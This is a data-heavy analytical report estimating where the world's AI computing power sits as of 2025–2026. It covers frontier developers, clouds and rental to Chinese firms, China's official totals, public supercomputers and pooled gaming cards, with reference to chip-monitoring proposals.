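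Some regional clouds plan to become much larger. Saudi Arabia's Humain has announced up to 600,000 Blackwells, which would exceed CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025. But Air Street Press classes about 80% of the rack-mounted Blackwells in its index as announced only, and just under 5% as working.

### What the leading AI developers use

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' chips, which they share with other divisions. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power each leading developer had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

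| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's operating chips if a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use, and 51% if it takes two. The same uncertainty explains why Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gives a range for OpenAI, which it estimates used 10 to 15% of the world's operating computing power at the end of 2025. It concludes that the top five together probably used less than half.

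The estimate for OpenAI is the firmest because the company's disclosed power capacity and its reported cloud bill lead to similar figures. The reported bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, enough to rent about 1.6 million H100e at market rates by the end of the year.

Estimates of Anthropic's computing power based on capacity and on spending conflict. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42% of what OpenAI spent. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and its Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's chips, which could explain some of the difference. The memo's figure may also be too high. But Amazon's Indiana campus alone gave Anthropic about 470,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), so Anthropic's total can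 hardly be much below the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

The DeepMind figure is the product of two guesses. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of Google's 5 million H100e was running, which gives 3.4 million. It then estimates DeepMind's share of that. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's AI computing power serves its cloud business, where business customers use DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that Gemini took up 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind took 57% of the other half. This averages to 46% of the running total, or 1.6 million H100e. Any share from a third to two thirds would be reasonable.

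A similar calculation assumes that Meta's laboratory gets about half of the company's chips, an input Epoch AI calls "vibe-sy". The evidence is mixed. In early 2025 Meta said most of the year's capital spending would go to its core business, but by the end of the year it was promising the laboratory more computing power per researcher than any competitor.

When a cloud company sells access to another firm's model, either company could be counted as the user of the chips. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI can't reassign them to research, and guesses that including them would raise the total by up to 25%. It includes the equivalent chips in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for them.

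OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 18% of what was running, and they are almost certainly using a larger share now. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, and expected to spend about $50 billion on it in 2026, three times as much as the year before. If both companies quadruple their computing power in 2026, they will end the year with close to 12 million H100e, more than a quarter of the likely operating total. In a simple case from Epoch AI, the two start with a 20% share and grow a third faster than the rest of the world. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five.

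A project that absorbed the leading developers would therefore take up a growing share of the world's hardware even if it never took over anyone else's. But once the developers use most of the chips, they can expand only as fast as factories produce new ones.

### Advertising, recommendation and rented capacity

About 10 million of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 were used for something other than the leading developers' work. The most visible of these uses are advertising and recommendation. The systems that select what appears in an Instagram feed are now large models built on the same principles as chatbots, and Meta credits them with much of its revenue growth. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that Meta used about 800,000 H100e for such systems and its other products. Google used perhaps 700,000 for internal work outside DeepMind, including advertising, search, maps and self-driving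 cars. Together, Meta and Google's uses made up almost a tenth of the running total.

Most of the remaining 8 million or so belonged to cloud companies, with about a million in China. The cloud companies' customers include smaller AI developers, businesses that run freely downloadable models, and firms that work on image generation, biology or robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also use some of their chips for their own products and AI laboratories. Epoch AI says it can't tell whether the hyperscalers as a group devote more chips to cloud rental, their laboratories or their products.

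Companies can also change what a chip is used for much faster than they can build a data center. Meta moved toward frontier AI within months in 2025. In 2026 Musk's company, itself a frontier developer, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its first large data center, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of its second, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic the use of a large share of the company's chips without changing who owned them.

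### Easy to find, hard to attribute

Concentrated ownership makes most of the chips easy to find. Seven American companies (the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI) held about 78% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the US government could ask each of them for an inventory. The companies could hardly hide their main sites, because 100,000 Blackwell chips and their servers need more than 200 megawatts of power. Investors also expect financial accounts, and CoreWeave's were detailed enough for outsiders to reconstruct its fleet of chips.

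Epoch AI's ownership data do not record which country a chip is in. American hyperscalers often build abroad, and as of early 2026 Epoch's separate list of large data centers covered only a minority of the world's chips. An authority with legal power over an owner could get the chips' locations by asking, but for the 3.3 million H100e in the "Other" category, it would first have to identify the owners.

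Renting creates a different problem, because a cloud company may not know what a customer is computing or whether the customer is passing the capacity on to someone else. It does know who pays the bill and how heavily the machines are used. Resale is routine even among the largest firms. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from neoclouds and lets its own customers use them. At the Abilene campus, the data center firm Crusoe and the investment company Blue Owl own or share the site, Oracle buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

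American rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but, as of May 2026, did not restrict Chinese companies from renting them through foreign clouds. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies were renting between about 670,000 and 9 million H100e. For the maximum, King started with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracted the chips of companies that run no cloud, the chips sold to China and those set aside for the leading American developers. After King also sorted through the "Other" category, about 9 million remained that anyone could rent. The minimum comes from press reports of known deals, and King thinks the true number is probably near it. If cloud companies know the true number, they have not shared it with the public or, as far as King is aware, with the US government.

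In December 2025, the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 35,000 H100e. An inspector visiting the Japanese provider would find all the chips in place, even though Tencent was renting them. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on contracts of five to seven years, and that at least eleven entities linked to the Chinese state have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

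Only the cloud companies' customer records could fill this gap, but collecting them carries risks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments could use computing hardware to see who is developing AI and to enforce limits on it, but warns that badly designed measures would threaten privacy and concentrate power. Unlike an inventory of chips, a record of what each customer runs could reveal a great deal about private business. The governments behind a sanctioned project would need something close to such a record to know whether rented chips were training a rival model.

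## How much do China, other governments and universities hold?

At the end of 2025, China had 1.6 to 2 million H100e on its own territory, or 8 to 10% of the world's AI computing power. Chinese companies rented perhaps another million H100e abroad. Public bodies worldwide, including universities, probably owned no more than 2 or 3% of the world total.

### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published estimates of China's share range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they include different chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 5%, the lowest, includes Huawei's output and the chips that Nvidia and AMD sold legally to Chinese buyers, but not smuggled chips or capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

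*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses much the same sales data and adds the missing groups. The table uses its median estimates and shows shares of a world total of 20 million H100e.

| Chips counted | H100e | Running total | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 460,000 | 2% |
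| Made by Huawei | 700,000 | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Made by nine other Chinese companies | 200,000 | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Smuggled into China | 450,000 | 1.8 million | 9% |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 14% |

The first two rows are essentially Epoch AI's 5%. The third is small because most Chinese chips are slow. Alibaba's chip division, for example, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, which together equal about 70,000 H100e.

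ChinaTalk's 90% interval for the final total runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. In a companion article, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing. Because the ranges are so wide, some of that agreement must be luck, and ChinaTalk claims only that its figure is right to within an order of magnitude.

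The other common figure, about 11%, can mean two different things. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's ownership data and gives China about 5% of the world total in H100e but 11.5% in electric power. Both percentages describe the same chips, which use more electricity than average for the same computing power. For instance, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia provides about 81,000 H100e from 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. That is about twice what OpenAI's fleet used at the end of 2025.

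Counting smuggled chips also brings China's share to about 10%, measured in H100e. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 2 million H100e in the country. The 11.5% share of electric power leaves out smuggled chips, so it doesn't confirm this estimate. Adding them would raise that share to about 14%.

*Compute Power by Geography*, by Visuals for Humans, gives a third figure of this size, 10.8% of the combined 16-bit speed of 482 known clusters. It excludes any clusters that haven't been found. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, using Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little.

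H100e with smuggled chips included is the best of these measures for judging who could train a rival model, since a smuggled chip computes as fast as a legal one. However, it understates China's capacity for inference. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, but ChinaTalk argues that an H20 may outperform an H100 at serving models because of its fast memory. The measure may also overstate the computing power of Huawei's chips, because nobody outside China has shown how close they come to their rated speed in large clusters.

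The rented million is the least certain row in the table. Much of it consists of large projects in Southeast Asia, above all a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. Chinese companies could probably train large models on these chips, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending signals to and from China. The chips in a training run exchange data inside the data center, so the engineers' distance hardly matters. But a sanctioned project could treat the rented million differently from the rest, because the chips are under other governments' jurisdiction and their owners could end the leases.

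### The official Chinese figure

China's government publishes a national total for what it calls intelligent computing power, while the United States publishes no comparable figure. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry, said in April 2026 that the total had reached 1,882 exaFLOP/s at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). One exaFLOP/s is a billion billion operations a second. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint of a South China Morning Post article, reported that the official figure was more than 6,000 times that for China's machines on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The article raised the possibility of a "dark pool" of computing power.

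The figure equals about 1.9 million H100e, based on the H100's 16-bit speed of 990 trillion operations a second. That is close to what ChinaTalk and Epoch AI found by counting chips.

This conversion is right only if the ministry counts 16-bit operations. Xinhua (2026) labels the June 2026 total of 2,185 exaFLOP/s "FP16", meaning 16-bit, and reports a rise of 177% in a year. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) gives the total a year earlier as 788, and 788 plus 177% is 2,183, so the ministry must have used the same precision both times. The March figure fits between these two totals. Its size also rules out 32-bit operations. An H100 does about 67 trillion of those a second, so China would have needed 28 million H100s, more than the whole world had bought.

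The newest total, 2,592 exaFLOP/s at the end of September 2026, comes from Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). The end-of-2025 figure in the next table comes from the National Data Administration, as reported in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

| End of | Official total (exaFLOP/s) | H100e at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
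| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

Older official figures don't belong in this series. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites a ministry total of 90 exaFLOP/s for the end of 2024. The total six months later was almost nine times as high. Nobody could have installed that much hardware so quickly, so the ministry must have changed how it counts.

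The TOP500 is the wrong comparison because it ranks computers by how fast they solve a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need and AI does not. An H100 reaches at most 67 trillion operations a second at 64 bits, a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. The Star adjusts for this and gets 120 to 230 exaFLOP/s, still far above the TOP500 entries.

The rest of the gap exists because entering the list is voluntary. Jack Dongarra, one of its founders, said in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines as tensions with the United States grew. Companies that build AI data centers rarely enter them. The same comparison would make the United States look just as secretive. If it hosted 72% of the world's chips at the end of 2025, it had about 14,000 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, nearly 8,000 times the speed of El Capitan, the fastest machine on the list.

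Chinese reports of the official total don't explain whether it includes smuggled chips, small chips outside data centers or hardware waiting for power. Some of its growth may come from better counting. The ministry announced in September 2026 that it now monitors computing power across the whole country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The total also measures capacity rather than use, and Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) put the utilization rate of all the country's computing facilities at 71.4%.

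### What 2026 added in China

Huawei is China's largest chip maker, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits its output. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Nvidia ships around 20 million H100e this year, Huawei would produce less than 800,000, compared with about 530,000 in 2025. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a report by the venture capital firm Wing, gives a much lower ceiling of 250,000 to 300,000 chips of the 910C class. At the 910C's rated speed, that is 190,000 to 230,000 H100e, which would mean Huawei's output fell by more than half from 2025.

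Cambricon matters much less. Even triple its 2025 sales would add under 100,000 H100e in 2026.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the official total, which rose by about a million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. Chinese factories could have supplied most of that increase only if Huawei's output was near the top of the range. The rest would be imports, legal or smuggled, or older chips that the ministry had not counted before. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, December 4, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts.

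If the official total kept growing at the same pace after September, it is about 2.9 million H100e in early December, or 6% of the roughly 50 million sold worldwide. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of a 10% share would give 5 million. The lower number fits Huawei's memory shortage better, but the higher one could be right if the ministry misses most of the smuggled chips.

Export policy could change China's total faster than Huawei's chip production can. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, if the United States allowed the sale of 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Those chips alone, equal to 3 million H100e, would exceed the official total for September.

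Without such imports, China's share will probably keep falling. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these differences would leave Huawei with about 1% of Nvidia's output. Beijing still aims for 9,800 exaFLOP/s by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). That equals about 10 million H100e, a fifth of what the world's customers have already bought.

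### Europe, the Gulf and other host countries

If the United States hosts 72% of the world's AI computing power and China about 10%, all other countries together host the remaining 18%, or about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. Some of that is in data centers that American cloud companies own.

Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power, or 1 million H100e. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, December 2025) gives that share, and Europe 2031 gives the same figure, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the European Union alone below 5%. Such estimates tend to draw on the same public lists of clusters, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

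Europe's share may already be lower. Europe 2031 expects the continent's known AI data centers to reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It estimates the world total at 30 gigawatts at the start of that year, growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would bring it to 66 gigawatts by the end. Europe would then have 3%, though the database misses some ordinary data centers that also hold AI chips. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's Indiana campus, which has 470,000 H100e. If Europe hosts a million H100e, more than half of that computing power is in places that don't appear on public lists.

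Taking Europe's 5% from the 18% leaves about 13%, or 2.6 million H100e, for countries such as Malaysia, Japan, India, Canada and the Gulf states. Their governments do not always know who holds the chips. In December 2026 Malaysia asked the United States which firms were importing advanced Nvidia chips, because its own authorities lacked proper records (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). One of the region's largest buyers is Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, equivalent to about 130,000 chips at $35,000 each. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes the company's ownership as opaque and possibly linked to China.

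The Gulf states and several other countries have announced far more AI computing power than they operate. Europe 2031 lists gigawatt-scale projects totaling 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea, 3.6 in Canada, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 in Brazil. Together they total almost 24 gigawatts, close to what all the world's AI data centers drew at the start of 2026. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI cluster known to be operating in South Korea, Australia or Italy.

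The announced projects will matter sooner in countries that build faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The figure for the Emirates does not include delays from the war with Iran, whose military has threatened OpenAI's planned data center there. The European Union's main public program, the AI Gigafactories, is slower still. It drew 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later the Commission had not issued its call for proposals and nobody had started building.

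So the 18% will change slowly. A data center approved in Germany today would typically start running in 2030. If a sanctioned project began next year, the data centers outside it would mainly be ones already built or under construction.

### Public supercomputers, research clouds and universities

Public research machines are the best documented part of the outside stock, because their operators publish how many chips they have. The table lists some of the largest in the United States and Europe as of 2025, converted at each chip's rated 8-bit speed.

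| Machine | Operator | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US Energy Department, Illinois | 63,744 Intel Max | about 54,000 |
| El Capitan | US Energy Department, California | about 44,000 AMD MI300A | about 44,000 |
| JUPITER | Jülich research center, Germany | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | about 24,000 |
| Alps | National supercomputing center, Switzerland | 10,752 Nvidia GH200 | about 11,000 |
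| Frontier | US Energy Department, Tennessee | about 38,000 AMD MI250X | about 7,000 |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, UK | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | about 5,400 |
| Leonardo | Cineca, Italy | 13,824 Nvidia A100 | about 4,400 |
| LUMI | CSC, Finland | about 12,000 AMD MI250X | about 2,300 |

Together these eight have about 150,000 H100e, or less than 1% of the world total at the end of 2025. CoreWeave alone had more than five times as much. Some of the figures are low because the machines are old. Frontier was the world's fastest supercomputer when it opened in 2022, but each of its chips is worth only about a fifth of an H100 at 8 bits. The scientists who use these machines also need 64-bit arithmetic to simulate climate, materials or nuclear weapons, so the designers spent money on capabilities that an AI company would not want.

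A single new machine could have more computing power than everything in the table combined. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced plans to build Solstice with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The system would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or about 250,000 H100e.

Governments often don't own the chips in the national research clouds they fund for scientists and startups. India's national AI program offers subsidized time on about 38,000 chips owned by private cloud companies. The US pilot of a national AI research resource hands out computing time contributed by agencies and companies. The British equivalent is built around publicly funded machines, including Isambard-AI.

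Individual universities own very little AI computing power. Princeton bought 300 H100s for its language model research, and Stanford's shared AI cluster has 248. Both are still well above the limit of 16 H100e that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, so their proposed agreement would subject many university computing centers to inspection.

### The falling public share

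Public bodies used to hold most of the largest AI machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each used AI chips, was on a single campus and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the speed of the world's leading AI supercomputer. The leader in 2019 was Summit, a US Energy Department machine with 27,648 Nvidia V100s. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, over 50 times as fast. Companies' share of the total speed in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%.

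That 20% is almost certainly too high for the world as a whole, because the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of existing capacity and misses companies' machines far more often than governments'. Governments announce their supercomputers and enter them on the TOP500, while Google, for example, publishes little about where its TPUs are. If the dataset included every public machine, the public share of all AI computing power in early 2025 would have been a fifth of 10 to 20%, or 2 to 4%.

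The public share has probably fallen since. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. If those rates also hold for total capacity, the public share shrinks by about 30% a year and would be 1 to 2% in December 2026, or 500,000 to 1 million H100e.

The estimate of the worldwide public share is less certain because the line between public and private is unclear in China. State-controlled China Mobile is building its own AI data centers, and China Daily reports that the company plans gigawatt-scale parks. Counting such companies as public would raise the worldwide public share by several percentage points at most, since all of China has 6 to 10% of the world's AI computing power.

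### Military and intelligence holdings

There is little reliable information about the chips that armed forces and intelligence agencies use. The largest known military machine is El Capitan, which the US Energy Department uses mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft and other companies, which run separate data centers for classified work. Those chips belong to the companies, so the companies' ownership totals should already include them. It is unclear whether China's official total includes its army's computers.

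Secret machines probably don't add much to the world total. If an American agency bought Nvidia chips through a server maker, those chips would already be counted in the 3.3 million H100e with no identified owner. The total would leave out only chips that an agency had designed and made for itself.

Electric power sets another rough limit. News reports put the capacity of the US National Security Agency's data center in Utah at about 65 megawatts when it opened in the 2010s. If the agency filled the whole site with AI chips, it could run around 50,000 H100e at about 1.3 kilowatts each, or 0.1% of what customers worldwide have bought.

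## How much computing power sits in gaming graphics cards and former mining hardware?

The world's desktop gaming cards have a combined rated speed of about 16 million H100e, assuming 200 million cards at 0.08 H100e each. Both inputs are rough, and the total could be anywhere from 9 to 25 million. By rated speed, gamers own about a third as much AI computing power as all the buyers of data center chips. Very little of it could train a large model, because the cards have small memories and sit in separate homes. Cryptocurrency mining left few useful chips behind, but AI companies now rent the large electricity connections built for it.

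### The number of cards

Jon Peddie Research, an American market research firm, counts the desktop graphics cards that manufacturers ship each quarter. Its *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter* gives 11.5 million for the last quarter of 2025, and its *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* gives 12.5 million for the second quarter of 2026. Its quarterly figures add up to about 35 million cards in 2024, 44 million in 2025 and 24 million in the first half of 2026.

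These are cards shipped, not sold, as PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) points out, so some were still on warehouse shelves. PC Gamer also gives 11.9 million for the quarter that the firm first put at 11.5 million, a 3% revision that makes little difference here.

The number of older cards that still work is harder to estimate. Manufacturers shipped roughly 160 million cards from 2020 through 2023. *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, assumed that cards last six years on average and that about two thirds fail between four and a half and seven and a half years. The group based this on anecdotes and called it highly speculative. If the assumption holds, about 110 million of the 160 million still work, as do nearly all of the cards shipped since. Adding 12 million for each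 of the last two quarters of 2026 gives a total of about 240 million.

Not all working cards are in use, because many owners put the old one in a drawer when they upgrade. Jon Peddie Research forecasts an installed base of 193 million desktop cards in 2030, which suggests that fewer than 240 million are in use. But its forecasts have changed a lot. In December 2024, its *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) forecast only 119 million by 2028. A reasonable estimate is 200 million cards in use, with a range of 150 to 250 million.

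None of these figures includes gaming laptops. Peddie expects about 12% of PCs to have a separate graphics chip over the next five years, and the world to have 3 billion PC graphics processors by 2029, most of them built into the main processor. If 12% of the 3 billion were separate chips, there would be 360 million, or about 160 million for laptops after subtracting desktop cards. Laptop chips run slower to save power and avoid overheating. At 0.05 H100e each, they would add 8 million H100e. The 16 million excludes them because this estimate is much weaker than the one for desktop cards, since the 12% describes future PCs.

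### The speed of an average card

Nvidia's RTX 5070, a popular mid-priced card, does about 247 trillion 8-bit operations a second without shortcuts, an eighth of what an H100 does. Nvidia advertises 988 trillion, but that figure assumes 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero. The RTX 3060 from 2021 does about 102 trillion by the same measure as the 247 trillion, or a twentieth of an H100.

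The best evidence about which cards people own is a monthly survey by Valve, the company behind Steam, the largest online store for PC games. In November 2026 the RTX 5070 was the most common card but was in only 3.68% of the computers surveyed, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). Because so many models are in use, the next table groups cards by memory, using shares from the November survey. Each row's speed is the midpoint of the typical cards' rated 8-bit speeds, except in the last row, where the speed is a guess.

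| Card memory | Share of computers | Typical cards | H100e per card | H100e per 100 computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.0% | RTX 4060 | 0.06 | 2.1 |
| 12 GB | 20.8% | RTX 3060, RTX 5070 | 0.09 | 1.9 |
| 16 GB | 17.1% | RTX 5060 Ti, RTX 5070 Ti | 0.14 | 2.4 |
| 24 GB | 2.3% | RTX 3090, RTX 4090 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Other | 24.8% | Older cards, built-in graphics | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The total is 7.5 H100e per 100 computers, or an average of about a thirteenth of an H100 each. Many computers in the last row have no graphics card. Without that row, the average rises to about an eleventh.

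The survey is voluntary, and its sample changes from month to month. In the summer of 2026, HotHardware reported that 25.9% of the computers had 16 GB of graphics memory and 25.3% had 8 GB. By November the shares were 17.1% and 35.0%. Gamers can't have swapped that many good cards for worse ones in a few months. *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal* (Lilly, 2026) attributed a similar jump in October to a change in which regions took part. The average speed hardly depends on this. With the summer shares for 8 GB and 16 GB cards, it is 0.081 H100e instead of 0.075.

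A more serious problem is that people who play games on Steam probably have better cards than people who don't. The true average could therefore be as low as 0.06 H100e per card, and the highest value the survey supports is about 0.10. That puts the total between 9 million H100e (150 million cards at 0.06) and 25 million H100e (250 million cards at 0.10).

### An older count of all graphics processors

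AI Impacts estimated that all the world's graphics processors and TPUs could do about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in early 2023, with a range of 1.4 to 7.8 × 10²¹. It multiplied each year's spending on graphics processors by the FLOP/s a dollar bought that year, then subtracted the capacity of processors that had probably failed. TPUs made up less than 1% of the total.

Nearly all of this figure is in 32-bit operations, and dividing it by the H100's 32-bit or 16-bit speed doesn't give a valid H100e count. AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply matrices of low-precision numbers, and gaming cards have fewer of these circuits. An RTX 3060 is a fifth as fast as an H100 at 32 bits but only a twentieth as fast at 8 bits. For the 2023 total, the 32-bit conversion gives 60 million H100e, more than all the AI chips sold to date, and the 16-bit conversion gives 4 million.

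The count still shows how recently consumers owned most of the world's suitable hardware. If the world had 200 million gaming cards in early 2023, with half of today's average speed, they would have come to about 8 million H100e. Nvidia's data center sales over the previous year came to less than 300,000 H100e. On those figures, consumers were ahead by a factor of more than 20, but they are now behind by a factor of three.

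### What memory and slow connections take away

Memory size is the easiest discount to measure. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits each, so holding it would take nine 16 GB cards, and training it would take several times more memory. Anyone pooling gaming cards would probably leave out those with less than 16 GB. In the November survey, only a fifth of the computers had cards with at least 16 GB, but those cards accounted for about 40% of the total speed. With the summer shares, the figure is about half. This discount alone reduces the 16 million H100e to between 6 and 8 million.

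Memory speed is less of a problem. The RTX 5070 reads its memory at 672 GB a second, a fifth of the H100's roughly 3,350, but it has only an eighth of the H100's computing speed. A gaming card is therefore better at inference than its H100e suggests, provided the model fits on it. A model with 12 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up about 6 GB and fits on the most common kind of card.

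Larger models need several cards working together, so the speed of the connections between cards matters. An H100 can send data to neighboring cards at 450 GB a second. Gaming cards in the same computer have to communicate through their slots, which carry 32 or 64 GB a second each way. Cards in different homes have to communicate over the internet, and a decent home connection uploads perhaps 50 megabits (about 6 MB) a second, some 70,000 times slower than the H100's link.

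In ordinary training, each group of chips works out how the model's stored numbers should change and shares the result with the other groups before the next step. Sharing one full set of changes for the 140 GB model takes an H100 about a third of a second. Over the home connection it takes more than six hours, so 10,000 such steps would take seven years. Researchers have found ways to share changes less often and to compress them, though only in runs far smaller than a frontier model's.

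Running one model across several homes is also slow. If five households each hold a fifth of a chatbot's stored numbers, every word or word fragment in an answer has to pass through all five in turn. A message between two homes typically takes about 30 milliseconds, so the chatbot can't produce more than about seven fragments a second, however fast the cards are.

### Part-time machines and their owners

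Home computers are off for most of the day, and owners need their graphics cards while playing. Nobody has measured how many hours a typical card would be free. Six hours a day seems a fair guess, which would cut the available computing power to a quarter of what the cards could supply running all day.

Each owner also has to agree to take part. The best precedent is Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. When it was studying the coronavirus in 2020, more than a million people took part, or about one for every 200 gaming cards, and their computers together exceeded 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The cause was popular, many people were in lockdown, and anyone could install the software in a few minutes.

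The next table applies the discounts in order to a group of volunteers who want to train one large model.

| Discount | H100e left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 million | Shipments and Steam survey |
| Only cards with 16 GB or more | 6.4 million | Steam survey |
| Six hours of use a day | 1.6 million | Guess |
| One owner in 200 takes part | 8,000 | Folding@home |
| Half the speed lost to slow connections | 4,000 | Guess |

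Folding@home gives a similar figure. Its 10¹⁸ FLOP/s was about a four-thousandth of AI Impacts' total for 2023, and the same share of 16 million H100e is 4,000. This matches the first estimate more closely than it should, because it doesn't include the memory discount. Still, volunteers could probably gather thousands of H100e, not hundreds of thousands. Even Voltage Park, one of the smaller neoclouds, has 24,000.

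A buyer who collects the cards in a single building can recover most of the lost speed, because the cards can run all day over fast local cables. The buyer also has no volunteers to recruit. At the launch price of $549 each, the 128 RTX 5070s needed to supply 16 H100e cost about $70,000, while 16 H100s cost about $500,000. The gaming cards would draw about 32 kilowatts, three times as much as the H100s, and the buyer would have to manage 128 cards with 12 GB of memory each. Workshops in China have already rebuilt RTX 4090s with 48 GB of memory for use in servers.

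The limit of 16 H100e that Scher and colleagues proposed for unmonitored groups of chips would apply to such a room too. It would be harder to enforce for gaming cards than for H100s, because shops don't record who buys gaming cards, and 128 of them are only a thousandth of what manufacturers ship in a day.

### The AI Futures Project's 5% to 10%

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together and put almost all AI chips in data centers that both sides inspect. The inspections would not cover phones and personal computers. The plan estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. That post appeared on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander,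 who helped write parts of the plan.

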